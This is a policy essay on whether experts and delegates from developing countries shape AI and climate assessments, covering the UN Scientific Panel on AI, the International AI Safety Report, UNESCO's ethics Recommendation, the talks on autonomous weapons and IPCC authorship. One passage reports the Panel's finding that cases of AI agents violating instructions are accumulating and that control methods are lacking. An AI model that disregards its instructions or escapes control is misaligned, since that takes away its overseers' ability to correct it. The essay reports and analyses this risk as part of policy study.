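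Richer states could reply that a scientific panel has to earn its own credibility, and that governments are interested parties, since they buy surveillance systems, subsidise national AI companies and restrict chip exports. A channel open to every government would also be most useful to those with the staff to use it. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, for example, which favours delegations that can work through the night in shifts. A similar process could also be too slow, because an IPCC assessment cycle takes six to seven years and the Panel has to report every year. Governments also tend not to nominate their critics. Rodrigo Duterte's government, which prosecuted Ressa, would probably not have put her name forward.

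These arguments are partly about different powers. Oweke, who negotiated for the G77, says it wanted guidance on how the Panel ran and a say in who sat on it. He doesn't mention any power over its findings, though as the bloc's negotiator he may be giving the mildest version of its demands. The credibility argument is strong against letting governments approve text but much weaker against letting them suggest questions or names. Many rich states accept this more limited involvement elsewhere. For the International AI Safety Report, more than 30 countries and international organisations nominate advisers, who comment on drafts while the writers keep full control of the content.

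The final arrangement was closer to what richer states wanted. The G77 got consideration for governments' nominations and an Assembly vote on the members, but not the link it wanted. The Panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval.

There was wide agreement that the Panel should be independent of large technology companies and of the UN's own agencies, which compete for mandates and money. Oweke writes that states did not want to give the secretariat to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and preferred a working group drawn from several agencies. The office still coordinates the secretariat, with staff from the ITU and UNESCO. For the first report, three people from the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting, and nine rapporteurs came from UN bodies. The drafting staff answered to the Panel on content, but a state concerned about who influences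 the text should look at these twelve people as well as the 40 members.

### Company employees, donors and conflicts of interest

Four members work for large American technology companies: Abebe Tadesse at Microsoft, Joëlle Barral at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel at Meta and Silvio Savarese at Salesforce. Oweke doubts that the Panel can be insulated from the industry while they hold those jobs, and notes that critics have accused some of the companies of suppressing unfavourable research by their own employees.

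One argument for including company staff is that they understand how developers train and test systems, which matters because outsiders see so little of the companies' data. A ban on them would also have excluded one of the eight African members, since foreign companies run some of the better-funded AI laboratories on the continent. The four company employees are too few to outvote the other 36 members, but they can influence what their colleagues regard as realistic, and readers can't tell whether they did.

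Members of the UN Panel must declare financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict, and they promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. But the public can't see the declarations, as Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, a week after the report appeared. Dignum had served on the advisory body that proposed the Panel, so the criticism came from someone sympathetic to the idea. The researchers added that the Panel names its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with roots in technology wealth) but not the amounts or conditions. They said that none of this is evidence of capture.

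They also compared the Panel with other scientific bodies. The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports, and the IPCC keeps declarations confidential but has a standing committee review them. They recommend the most open of these models for the Panel, along with a conflict-of-interest committee and rules on when a member must step aside.

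The question came back in September 2026, when Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, reported for Byline Times that the Panel had close ties to donors who had also financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose systems it assesses. According to Ahmed, the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest, which is a more serious admission than a general statement that members disclose their interests. It doesn't establish that anyone changed a finding, because a conflict can be anything from an old research grant to a current salary.

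The report contains much that a company or its investors would not have chosen to publish. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill, and it warned of regulatory capture and of wealth and power concentrating in a few firms. If donors or employers did affect the text, they more likely did so through the choice of evidence. Tucker and colleagues observe that the Panel criticises developers for assessing themselves while relying on benchmark scores and forecasts that come from developers or people close to them. A government with its own testing institute can discount those figures, but a low-capacity state has to trust the Panel, so it would gain the most from being able to read the declarations.

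### Two reports with the same chair

The easiest way to find out whether membership matters would be to give the same question to two groups with different memberships. Something slightly like this happened in 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February, five months before the Panel reported. The British government's AI Security Institute and Mila, the Montreal institute that Yoshua Bengio founded, provided its secretariat. Bengio chaired that report and co-chairs the Panel.

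Experts from developing countries helped write the UN Panel's report, but none of the 33 writers named in the Safety Report is listed with an institution in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Brazil, India, Indonesia and other developing countries nominated people to the Safety Report's Expert Advisory Panel, but the writers could accept or decline these advisers' technical feedback. Eighteen companies also reviewed the draft, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and two African firms, Digital Umuganda and Qhala.

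The reports differ most on language. The Safety Report has no section on it, but its introduction to capabilities mentions that systems perform worse in languages that are less common in their training data. The Panel treats language as one of its main findings. It says that AI models serve only a small fraction of the world's 7,000 languages, although more than 1,000 others already have enough speakers, data and digital infrastructure for developers to include them. It cites machine translations into and out of Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned smallpox into syphilis and intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides. It also reports that models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital text than in English.

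The Panel's membership probably influenced its coverage of language. Panel member Anna Korhonen co-wrote the study it cites for the figure of 1,000 languages, and another member, Tuka Alhanai, led a study it cites on improving models in African languages. A third member, Vukosi Marivate, co-founded Masakhane, a network of researchers who build language technology for Africa. The Panel had about three months to write, and met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. Because they had little time, its members probably drew on research they already knew.

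The pattern reflects the panelists' specialisms more than their nationalities. Korhonen is a Finn who works at Cambridge, and Alhanai works in the United Arab Emirates. A panel of 40 people with the same passports but no language researchers might easily have missed the subject. A low-capacity state may therefore benefit more from having the right specialist on a panel than from having a compatriot there.

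The two reports reached nearly the same finding on **labour**. Bengio and colleagues saw no effect on overall employment so far, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. The Panel cited a study of young American workers, whose employment in exposed occupations fell by about 15% relative to others, and Danish data that show almost no effect, and concluded that research does not yet allow a clear answer. The Panel added a warning that most of this research concerns advanced economies, large firms and formal jobs, so policies based on it may not suit the places where two thirds of the world's workers live. In Latin America, for instance, the workers most exposed to generative AI are urban, educated and formally employed.

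A more representative panel is more likely to insist on saying where evidence is missing, which is useful. But this did not give the Panel any new facts about street traders or smallholders, because hardly anyone had collected them. A body that reviews existing research can't collect the missing evidence itself.

The Panel's wording on catastrophic risk is more urgent than the Safety Report's, though one might have expected a panel with more members from poorer countries to sound calmer, or at least to focus on development. The Safety Report says that current systems lack the capabilities to cause a loss of control, in which AI operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, though relevant capabilities are improving. The Panel says that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking, that cases of AI agents violating instructions are accumulating,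 and that the gap between capabilities and risk management may lead to catastrophic outcomes.

Tucker and colleagues find it unclear why the Panel emphasises frontier AI and catastrophe over everyday harms and inequalities. They suspect the influence of a few people, noting that this emphasis matches the research agendas of some of the Panel's best-known members. Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, is the obvious candidate. He said in the United Nations press release that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, which is close to the language of the report. But Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, spoke of risks to "our species" in the same release, so the concern isn't unique to Bengio.

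Timing could explain the Panel's greater concern equally well. The Safety Report used evidence published before December 2025. In April 2026, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and the Panel gives that episode two pages. A group with the same members as the Safety Report's might also have become more worried.

#### Shared vocabulary

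The two reports also share concepts, which the newer one took from the older. Bengio and colleagues use "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting early, at the risk of locking in measures that don't work, and waiting for proof while harm occurs. The Panel adopted the term and cited the Safety Report for it. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report* page describes the same problem as a crucial challenge for decision-makers.

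The concept fits some countries better than others because it assumes that evidence will arrive, though perhaps too late. In a country where almost nobody studies the effects of AI, waiting may bring no evidence at all, so officials have to decide whether to act on studies from other countries.

The Panel's description of AI has a similar history. Its forty experts, from 37 countries, started from a definition written by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, and followed it closely. The OECD recommended this definition to the Dialogue in its own submission, and the EU's AI Act also adapted it. In the Panel's version, AI systems infer from inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content and decisions, with varying autonomy and adaptiveness. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that this version moves designers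 and developers further out of view, and that policies based on it will inherit the omission. He concedes that elsewhere the Panel names design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm. His argument matters to states that mostly import AI, because they need to know whom to hold responsible when a foreign system fails.

#### What the comparison cannot prove

Two reports are a very small sample, and they are not independent. Besides Bengio, Panel members Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf also worked on the Safety Report, as senior advisers. Mila, which helped run the Safety Report's secretariat, says that several members of its community contributed to the Panel's report. Similar findings may therefore reflect the same people and sources, so they are weak evidence that membership doesn't matter.

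The differences are no easier to interpret. The Safety Report's team narrowed its scope in 2026 to risks at the frontier of AI, partly to avoid duplicating the UN Panel. The 2025 edition had also covered bias, privacy and the environment. The 2026 edition's brief treatment of language could therefore come from the narrower scope, which any group of writers would have followed. The mandates, deadlines and cut-off dates also differed.

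Better evidence would come from the Panel's own drafts. If an early outline had no section on language and one appeared after particular members commented, that would be fairly direct evidence of influence. Tucker and colleagues have asked the Panel to publish meeting summaries, records of deliberation and responses to expert feedback, mainly to build trust. The same records would show whether members from low-capacity states raise different questions, and whether colleagues take them up. For now, readers have only a statement of "broad consensus" among 40 people, with no account of who disagreed about what. The next chance to see a difference is the annual report that the same 40 people will write for the Dialogue's second session, in New York in May 2027.

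### UNESCO's 24 drafters

UNESCO's ethics Recommendation began with a smaller group. In March 2020 the organisation's Director-General appointed 24 experts from its various regions to write a first draft, and Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria, chaired the group. UNESCO's 193 member states adopted the negotiated text in November 2021. The experts had freedom in drafting, and every state then had a chance to object, which in terms of Cash's framework gave the result a kind of legitimacy that the Panel's reports lack.

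The Recommendation has whole chapters on gender, culture, the environment and development cooperation, which the OECD's 2019 principles cover briefly or not at all. It repeatedly recommends attention to least developed countries, landlocked countries and small islands. One of its core values, living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies, rests on the idea that each person belongs to a greater whole. This idea resembles ubuntu, a southern African ethic that defines people through their relations with others.

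The chapters on culture and gender would probably have been included without the 24 experts, since culture is in UNESCO's name and gender equality is one of its two global priorities. The passage on interconnection is more likely to reflect the drafters' influence, although governments also had to accept it in negotiations. The process also had a drawback, because the United States, which has the most powerful AI companies, was out of UNESCO from 2018 to 2023 and took no part in adopting the text.

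UNESCO later based a readiness assessment on the Recommendation. It is a questionnaire about a country's laws, skills and infrastructure, and dozens of governments have used it, many of them in poorer countries. The Panel cites the questionnaire when explaining that AI capacity involves more than access to the technology, so at least one idea from a text that every UNESCO member negotiated has reached the UN's scientific assessment. This influence is modest, and Tucker and colleagues complain that the Panel spent more effort on the inadequacy of untested governance frameworks than on building on instruments already in use, including the Recommendation.

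## How does a technical gap weaken a state that has a seat?

Most governments take part in AI talks through their own diplomats, whether or not one of their nationals sits on the Panel. A technical gap can keep those diplomats from seeing or checking the evidence, covering every meeting, contesting the wording or following other forums. It can also leave them dependent on advisers who have their own interests. Support for these claims comes mostly from interviews and individual cases. Researchers have shown that poorer states send fewer people and speak less, but have had much less success in measuring how much those states lose as a result.

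### Evidence a state cannot see

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The companies restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and backed the US government's call to move faster to newer encryption standards, which don't have these weaknesses.

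A central bank in a low-capacity state gets useful free advice from this. But it also has to decide whether to spend next year's budget on new payment systems, and that depends on how serious the weaknesses are, which of its systems they affect and how soon an attacker might rediscover them. The companies plan to move their own systems by mid-2027, which suggests some urgency, but they have far more engineers than the bank. The public discussion wasn't much help either. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported for Axios, in *The world is not ending*, that conflicting warnings had unsettled financial markets all week.

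The secrecy is defensible because publication would have helped attackers, and the states slowest to replace their encryption, probably the poorest ones, would have been exposed for longest. The companies mention only the American government, which helped decide what the others would learn, so other rich countries may have known as little as poor ones. But a country with strong cryptographers can have them work on the problem, while the central bank has to trust the reassurance.

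Access to the models themselves is also uneven. In April 2026 Anthropic began giving selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview, a model that had found flaws in major operating systems. The programme grew to roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Defense One (2026), which left most countries with none. In June the US government blocked foreign access to Anthropic's two most advanced models, which surprised even Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*. An American executive order also lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the government's assessments of frontier models with developers and researchers, as Senator Budd's office explained in its *CAISI Letter* (2026), and diplomats can't cite assessments they haven't seen.

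The Scientific Panel partly fills this gap. On the United Nations page for its first report, Guterres describes the Panel's science as "available to every government". The page offers the executive summary in all six official UN languages, but the full report only in English and French. The Panel also has little to work with when a company or security agency withholds a finding.

### Claims a state cannot check

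Other evidence is public, but checking it takes equipment and specialists. The usual measure of equipment is AI computing capacity, meaning data centres full of the specialised chips that train and run large models. Oxford University researchers found such centres in only 32 countries, according to a count The New York Times published in June 2025. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the United States hosted about 75% of the computing power in their dataset and China about 15%. The dataset covered only 10 to 20% of the world's total and companies have built a great deal since, so the exact shares are uncertain, but no plausible correction would spread the capacity across most of the world. The ITU's *Annual AI Governance Report 2025* records that African participants in a 2025 UN discussion listed limited computing infrastructure among the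 reasons their continent risked being sidelined.

Hosting chips matters less for checking claims than for building models. A ministry in Lusaka can rent servers in Frankfurt and ask a commercial model test questions for a few dollars, but it still needs staff who know which questions to ask. For deeper checks, such as testing a model before its release, it also needs the developer's cooperation.

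Few governments have a public institute for testing advanced AI models. Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024 to share testing methods: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. India and China set up their own bodies in early 2025. Membership of the network overstates ability, since Australia announced its own institute only a year after joining. The British and American institutes have the best-documented record of testing companies' models before release.

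At the meeting the Global Network Initiative held in Geneva after the Dialogue, participants complained that the West dominates the safety institutes. That is roughly true of the institutes' network, where six of the ten founders are Western. But three of the others are rich Asian states, and Kenya is the only founder that isn't rich, so wealth seems to explain membership at least as well as region does.

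The share of the world's languages covered by tests is even smaller than the share of its countries covered by institutes. Africa has more than 2,000 languages, according to the ITU report. AfroBench (Jessica Ojo and colleagues, 2025), one of the broadest tests of language models on the continent, covers 64 of them, or about 3%. It measures how well models do tasks, not whether they behave safely. In a joint safety exercise in 2025, members of the network compared the safeguards of two open models in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu. Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 publications for *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025) and found that research focused so heavily on English that even other languages with plenty of digital text received little attention.

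Suppose a developer reports that its model refuses 98% of harmful requests. If the tests were in English, a delegate from Malawi doesn't know whether the figure holds in Chichewa, and probably nobody else in the room does either. The Global South Alliance's *Priorities for the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* therefore asks for safety claims to come with testing conditions, known limitations and failure rates broken down by language and gender. This request suits a small delegation because it takes little technical skill to make and puts the work on the developer.

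### One diplomat, many meetings

The most detailed account of how small missions cope comes from the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. For *Strained missions*, Bhila (2024) interviewed diplomats from ten small states in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. Each was the only person in their Geneva mission who dealt with disarmament. One recalled that a delegate from an arms-producing country had asked them which paragraph of the group's report they handled. The delegate assumed that every mission divided the report among several experts, but the small state's diplomat had to read all of it.

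These ten diplomats were in Geneva, where some small states have no mission, so the interviews probably understate the problem. A lone delegate at the AI Dialogue had to miss half of the parallel thematic discussions.

The number of forums makes this worse. The General Assembly's disarmament committee alone considers about 70 resolutions in a session. On AI, a ministry may have to follow the Dialogue, the summits, UNESCO and the ITU. Participants at the Global Network Initiative meeting said that clashing events made it hard to track the discussions that mattered. Small states respond by choosing which talks to join. One diplomat Bhila interviewed cited Barbados, which stays out of many talks but is strong enough on climate change to influence the negotiations. But choosing well takes some knowledge of the subject. Another diplomat, whose country concentrated on nuclear disarmament, thought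 it "far-fetched" even to think about autonomous weapons. According to Bhila, Singapore at first saw no merit in joining talks on autonomous weapons, and became a party to the underlying convention in 2023 after attending as an observer.

### Arguing over definitions

A delegate may attend the right meeting with no position to defend. Bhila found that most small developing states have no policy on emerging technologies, so their diplomats have to teach themselves the subject and then persuade their governments that it is worth pursuing. One diplomat said that other delegations could bring eight experts while theirs couldn't fly in one. Acting without the government's approval is also risky. When an African diplomat in New York pushed the issue of gender inequality in disarmament, the diplomat's government called with a strong warning about introducing concepts it had not discussed.

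A lack of technical expertise matters most when states argue about definitions, because a few words can decide what a rule covers. If a treaty covers only weapons that attack "without human intervention", a manufacturer might escape it by having a soldier press a button to approve each target, even if the soldier has two seconds and no means of judging. A technical adviser could help a delegate propose wording about how much time and information the operator must have. Without that help, the delegate may not notice the problem until a later meeting, when reopening the definition would annoy other delegations.

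### Advice from interested parties

A delegation without its own specialists has to rely on outside ones. UN agencies are an obvious source, but their rivalry over mandates and money can bias their advice. Oweke, the former G77 negotiator, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that agencies lobby governments to take positions that strengthen their mandates at other agencies' expense, and sometimes base their advice on self-serving interpretations of rules and procedure. A large foreign ministry can have its own lawyers check this advice. Oweke's is only one account, and he took part in some of these disputes, but the incentive he describes is plausible.

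Powerful partners also influence what some states say. One diplomat told Bhila that their delegation had thoughts on autonomous weapons but was waiting to see what its partners thought, meaning China and Russia. Other small states kept quiet about some issues in exchange for support in trade and development talks. That can be a sensible bargain, so a state's silence doesn't always mean ignorance.

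Companies have expertise that no ministry can match, and industry also pays for much of the research on AI. Oweke argues that this funding skews research towards commercial uses and away from effects on society, a worry that also applies to the Panel's members from industry. AI systems now offer cheaper help, which eases the problem of small missions a great deal, since a diplomat working alone can use one to review the whole report overnight and suggest amendments. But these systems can't supply evidence that nobody has published, and the strongest systems belong to the companies whose conduct the delegates are discussing.

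### What research on delegation size shows

In *Unequal Actors in Equalising Institutions* (2013), the political scientist Diana Panke used a survey of diplomats, interviews and statistical analysis to study how states of different sizes fare in the UN General Assembly, where each has one vote. States with small missions and ministries took part less actively, largely because their diplomats more often had no national position to argue for. That matches what Bhila's interviewees said about their capitals. The correlation doesn't prove that small staffs cause low participation, because a government with little at stake in a subject has reason both to employ few people on it and to say little about it. A state that speaks often also may not get its way.

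Heike Schroeder, Maxwell Boykoff and Laura Spiers examined attendance at UN climate conferences since the mid-1990s in *Equity and state representations in climate negotiations* (2012). They found that large emerging economies had greatly increased their delegations while many of the poorest and most vulnerable countries had fallen behind, and they suggested capping the number of delegates. Their data show that attendance was unequal, but not whether larger delegations changed the outcome. Headcounts also include people who never negotiate, so a delegation of twelve with nine observers may be weaker than one of three experienced negotiators. Klock and Castro (2022) call delegation size a key indicator of unequal capacity, and examined when smaller and poorer countries add non-state delegates to boost their numbers or send more experienced negotiators instead.

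*Determinants of bargaining success in the climate change negotiations* (Florian Weiler, 2012) addresses the outcome more directly by examining which characteristics of states are associated with getting what they want. This is a better question than who attended, but the answers are still correlations. Measures of bargaining success typically compare a state's position with the final result, so a silent state can score well because its position happened to be near the compromise, while a state that started from an extreme position can score poorly even if it moved everyone else a little.

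In *Steps toward enhanced parity* (2003), Pamela Chasek and Lavanya Rajamani treat preparation at home and strategy in the talks as parts of negotiating capacity, alongside the size of the delegation. They argue from experience and cases, with no statistical test. If they are right, paying for one more delegate to attend helps less than it seems to, because that delegate arrives with the same thin instructions.

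The autonomous-weapons talks are a rough test of how far income predicts participation. Bode (2019), in *Norm-making and the Global South*, cites earlier research by the campaign group Article 36, which found that poorer countries are less likely to attend, speak or hold a formal role at disarmament meetings. Bode's own counts for these talks show a smaller gap. Between 2014 and early 2019, 39 of the 72 parties from the Global South (54%) made formal contributions, compared with 35 of the other 53 (66%). The number of Global South contributors doubled between 2014 and 2018. However, these counts exclude states that had not joined the convention. Bhila counts 63 such states in the Global South, while Andorra was the only Western one.

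### Can votes and moral arguments make up for it?

Expertise may matter less than all this implies. Poor states have a majority of votes in the General Assembly, and they can make moral claims that technical experts are no better placed to judge than anyone else. Costa Rica introduced the concept and early documents for the Arms Trade Treaty, which the General Assembly adopted in April 2013, according to The Global Observatory. States also did not need to know how to build a warhead to support the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. By Bode's count, 98 of the 122 states that voted for it were from the Global South.

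Experts can also narrow a debate in ways that suit their employers. In the weapons talks, Bhila observed, practically all the permanent members of the Security Council held similar positions. Russia and the United States argued that existing humanitarian law already covered autonomous weapons, so states needed no new rules. As long as delegates debated how that law applied, the states with the most military lawyers had an advantage. More experts trained in the same tradition might not have changed the debate.

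The talks began in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on particularly harmful weapons. Its parties decide by consensus. In 2020 Costa Rica, Panama and the Philippines began putting forward joint positions. Their group had ten members when it submitted its first working paper in 2021 and fifteen by 2024, including Sierra Leone, Uruguay and Palestine. Its members argued that human control over force was valuable in itself, whether or not a machine could comply with humanitarian law. They then submitted a draft protocol. According to Bhila, the draft pushed the major powers to write their own proposals as draft articles, and one diplomat saw "a more ethical flavour" in the outcome reports of the talks, a further sign that those powers had compromised.

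That looks like epistemic influence, since small states had changed the question and some of the vocabulary. But the evidence is weaker than Bhila suggests, because it comes largely from diplomats assessing a campaign that some of them may have worked on, and he doesn't compare drafts. Bode notes that the central concept, "meaningful human control", came from the campaign group Article 36. The states contributed by taking up the campaigners' idea and arguing for it where campaigners had no vote.

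Expertise was a large part of the group's rise, which Bhila credits to diplomats with deep knowledge of the subject. The much larger African Group and Non-Aligned Movement had numbers and moral force, but one diplomat complained that whichever state was in the chair would reuse earlier statements with a few changes. Bode gives these groups more credit, pointing to the African Group's strongly worded call for a ban in 2018. Both accounts may be right, since a powerful statement of principle can still be useless as a draft. Delegation size can also be a poor measure of capacity. Another diplomat told Bhila that Palestine's delegation consisted of one woman, whose arguments were good enough that the Americans sought informal meetings with her. But diplomats rotate, and a state that relies on one exceptional person can lose its capacity when she moves to her next posting.

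Brazil spoke for 42 countries in September 2025 when it called the chair's draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 supported that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In September 2026, all 128 parties to the convention agreed a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, though campaigners accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). That October, 163 states supported a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots. At the convention's review conference in November, 98 states supported binding rules, equal to about three quarters of the number of parties, according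 to the coalition's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

On 21 November the parties agreed to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an international instrument. Some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", the conference president told AFP (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). Opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia left it unclear whether any future measures would be binding (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

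A lack of expertise doesn't explain that result, because Washington and Moscow could have withheld consent even from 98 well-staffed delegations with good arguments. Supporters of a treaty could avoid the veto by moving to the General Assembly. The Arms Control Association notes in *The Global South and Autonomous Weapons Controls* that Austria has led efforts to take the issue there. But a majority can't bind states that stay outside a treaty, which is why Bode expects the nuclear ban to affect mainly norms. Developing countries also disagree with one another. India is among the main opponents of negotiations, according to a Geneva philanthropic group quoted by Geo News.

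Votes and moral claims had the most influence when states were deciding whether to discuss autonomous weapons and in what terms. They had much less effect on whether the rules would bind anyone. The next stage will require more expertise, because the conference president expects the parties to work out which weapons humanitarian law already forbids and which they can only regulate. That means going through types of sensor, target and human supervision one at a time, and many small states will have only one diplomat in Geneva to do it.

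## Did more authors from developing countries change the IPCC's assessments?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has dealt with unequal expertise for far longer than any AI body. Two UN agencies founded it in 1988, and since the mid-1990s the share of its authors from outside rich countries has grown from about a quarter to about half. If having more authors from poorer countries changes the findings, the change should be visible in its reports by now.

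Adding authors from developing countries had a visible effect on the IPCC's assessments in places, but it was much smaller than the growth in authorship. In each of three well-known disputes over how climate research treats poor countries, critics outside the author teams raised the problem. Governments rewrote part of one summary and approved a caveat in another. Having authors from developing countries made little difference in any of the three, including one in which two of the disputed chapter's authors worked in India.

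### How governments and scientists divide the work

Each assessment has three main reports, on the physical science, the impacts of climate change and ways of limiting it. Experts first draft an outline for each report, which a plenary of the 195 member governments must approve by consensus. This is the easiest stage for a low-capacity state to influence, because one delegate can ask for a topic without knowing the research in detail. Small islands have had their own chapter in the impacts report since 2001, although they employ few climate scientists. Governments also use the outline to keep subjects out. According to *Governmental approval*, some have opposed terms such as "fossil fuel", in part because oil producers wanted to draw attention away from the main causes of climate change.

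Each government then nominates authors through an official called a focal point. For the current, seventh cycle, governments and observer organisations nominated 3,771 people, and the IPCC's Bureau, a committee of elected scientists, chose 664 of them (IPCC, 2025). Nominating someone takes little more than a letter, but a state needs qualified people and an official who knows the call is open. The secretariat surveyed focal points (IPCC, 2009), and of the 14 developing and transition (mostly ex-communist) countries that answered its question about nominations, seven had nominated nobody for the fourth report. The Central African Republic had nominated seven experts, and the IPCC had picked none of them. The survey drew only 38 replies, so its percentages are rough.

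The authors are volunteers. Experts comment on their first draft, experts and governments on the second, and governments once more before the final session. The authors have to consider every substantive comment, and the IPCC publishes the comments with their replies, which is more than contributors to the AI Dialogue got. A low-capacity state can comment from its own capital, but someone there has to read several thousand pages. Six of the 19 developing and transition countries that answered the 2009 survey had done no government review of the third and fourth reports, compared with two of 16 developed countries.

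At the last stage, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. They accept the underlying chapters as a whole, without editing them, and the chapter authors attend the session and can refuse wording that contradicts a chapter. Since approval needs consensus, one delegate from a small state can in principle hold up a sentence. But the final draft often arrives only a day or even an hour before the session, as the political scientist Hannah Hughes notes in *Politics of approval*.

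Larger developing countries have used this stage effectively. In 2014 governments dropped figures from the mitigation summary that grouped emissions by countries' income, after middle-income states objected that such groupings could prejudge who had to cut emissions. To exert this kind of influence, a delegation must be able to recognize the diplomatic consequences of a chart within hours.

### How many authors came from developing countries

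The first assessment, in 1990, had only about 100 authors, according to Carbon Brief's *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades*. The IPCC's own comparison of where authors came from begins with the second assessment. It appears in *Improving Participation of Developing/EIT Countries in the IPCC*, which Lee and van Ypersele published in 2009 when they were IPCC vice-chairs. The later figures in the table come from the IPCC's announcements of its author teams.

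| Assessment | Published | Authors from outside developed countries |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 1995 | 25% |
| Third | 2001 | 34% |
| Fourth | 2007 | 33% |
| Fifth | 2013–14 | 37% |
| Sixth | 2021–23 | 44% |
| Seventh | not yet published | 51% |

The figures for the second to fourth reports are based on the country of an author's employer. The latest figure seems to be based on citizenship, because Carbon Brief's *IPCC's seventh assessment has record high representation from global south* found that half of the new authors are citizens of the global south but only 42% work there. Measured by employer's country throughout, the rise since 1995 is therefore closer to 17 percentage points than to 26. The UN's AI panel also has more members who are citizens of the global south than members who work there.

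The averages also don't show large differences between reports and between countries. In 2007, developing countries supplied 35% of authors for the impacts report, which has regional chapters, but only 22% for the physical science report. The 664 current authors come from 111 countries, so 84 member states have none. Britain and the United States together have 114.

The IPCC began trying to fix this during its first cycle. In 1990, its Special Committee on the Participation of Developing Countries listed five obstacles: too little information, poor communication, too few trained people, weak institutions and lack of money. A Trust Fund that depends on voluntary contributions has since paid for delegates and authors from developing countries to travel. Since the early 1990s, each working group has had one co-chair from a developing country and one from a developed country. The IPCC's procedures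 (2018) call for at least one author from a developing country on each chapter team, and normally two or more. For the seventh assessment, 57 early-career scientists from developing and transition countries have joined as assistants to the chapter teams, according to ICTP's *Global Climate Excellence*.

Lee and van Ypersele reported that some travel money went unspent because the IPCC couldn't find enough experts or those it found had other commitments. Travel money was therefore not the main constraint. They added that the IPCC's mandate is to produce assessments, and that others are responsible for building up national research. Money is now short, however. Spending exceeded contributions in 2024 and 2025, and the secretariat projected that the IPCC's fund would be empty by the end of 2028, according to IISD's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026).

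### Who takes part, and where they trained

In *Who Participates in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and Why* (2011), Ho-Lem, Zerriffi and Kandlikar counted authors by country in the first four assessments. They found that 45% of countries had never supplied an author, and none of those countries was on the climate convention's list of industrialised states. Because an ordinary regression would be misleading with so many countries at zero, they used a model that separately estimates the chance that a country supplies no authors and the number that the remaining countries supply. The size of the economy, population, having English as a language and the level of higher education predicted participation.

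These are correlations, and the four characteristics tend to occur together. But the IPCC cannot change any of them, which may explain why the figures have changed slowly despite three decades of invitations and air fares. Hughes's *Actors, activities and forms of authority in the IPCC* reports that some scholars hold the IPCC responsible for uneven authorship, while others blame national income and research spending.

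Nationality is also a poor guide to what an author brings to an assessment. For *Patterns of Authorship in the IPCC Working Group III Report* (2016), Corbera, Laura Calvet-Mir, Hughes and Matthew Paterson collected the CVs of the people who wrote the fifth assessment's mitigation report, recorded where each had studied and worked, and mapped who had published with whom. More authors had trained in the United States and Britain than anywhere else, including many who represented other countries. A small group often wrote together. European authors often collaborated with colleagues from the large emerging economies, while Americans mostly wrote with one another. Economists, engineers and natural scientists dominated, and there were almost no humanities scholars.

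Corbera and his colleagues concluded that wider geographical participation may bring in fewer new viewpoints than people had assumed. That is plausible, but their evidence is about careers, and a doctorate from an American university doesn't permanently determine a person's opinions. A direct test would compare what authors with different training argued for inside the chapter teams. In *Adverse Climate*, people involved in the sixth assessment recount cases in which colleagues marginalised contributions from the global south. Such accounts can't show how common this was, but they are a reminder that people who join a chapter team may still have their views ignored.

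Authors can also assess only research that exists. In 2022 the IPCC still relied mainly on researchers and studies from Europe, North America and Oceania, according to PreventionWeb's *ANALYSIS-Climate science struggles with 'blind spots' in developing nations*. Most developing countries in the 2009 survey thought the IPCC made too little use of their "grey literature", meaning government reports, project evaluations and other work outside academic journals. The fourth assessment's chapter on Latin America did use such work, which one respondent attributed to a shortage of scientific papers. Regional authors probably did widen what counted as evidence in that chapter.

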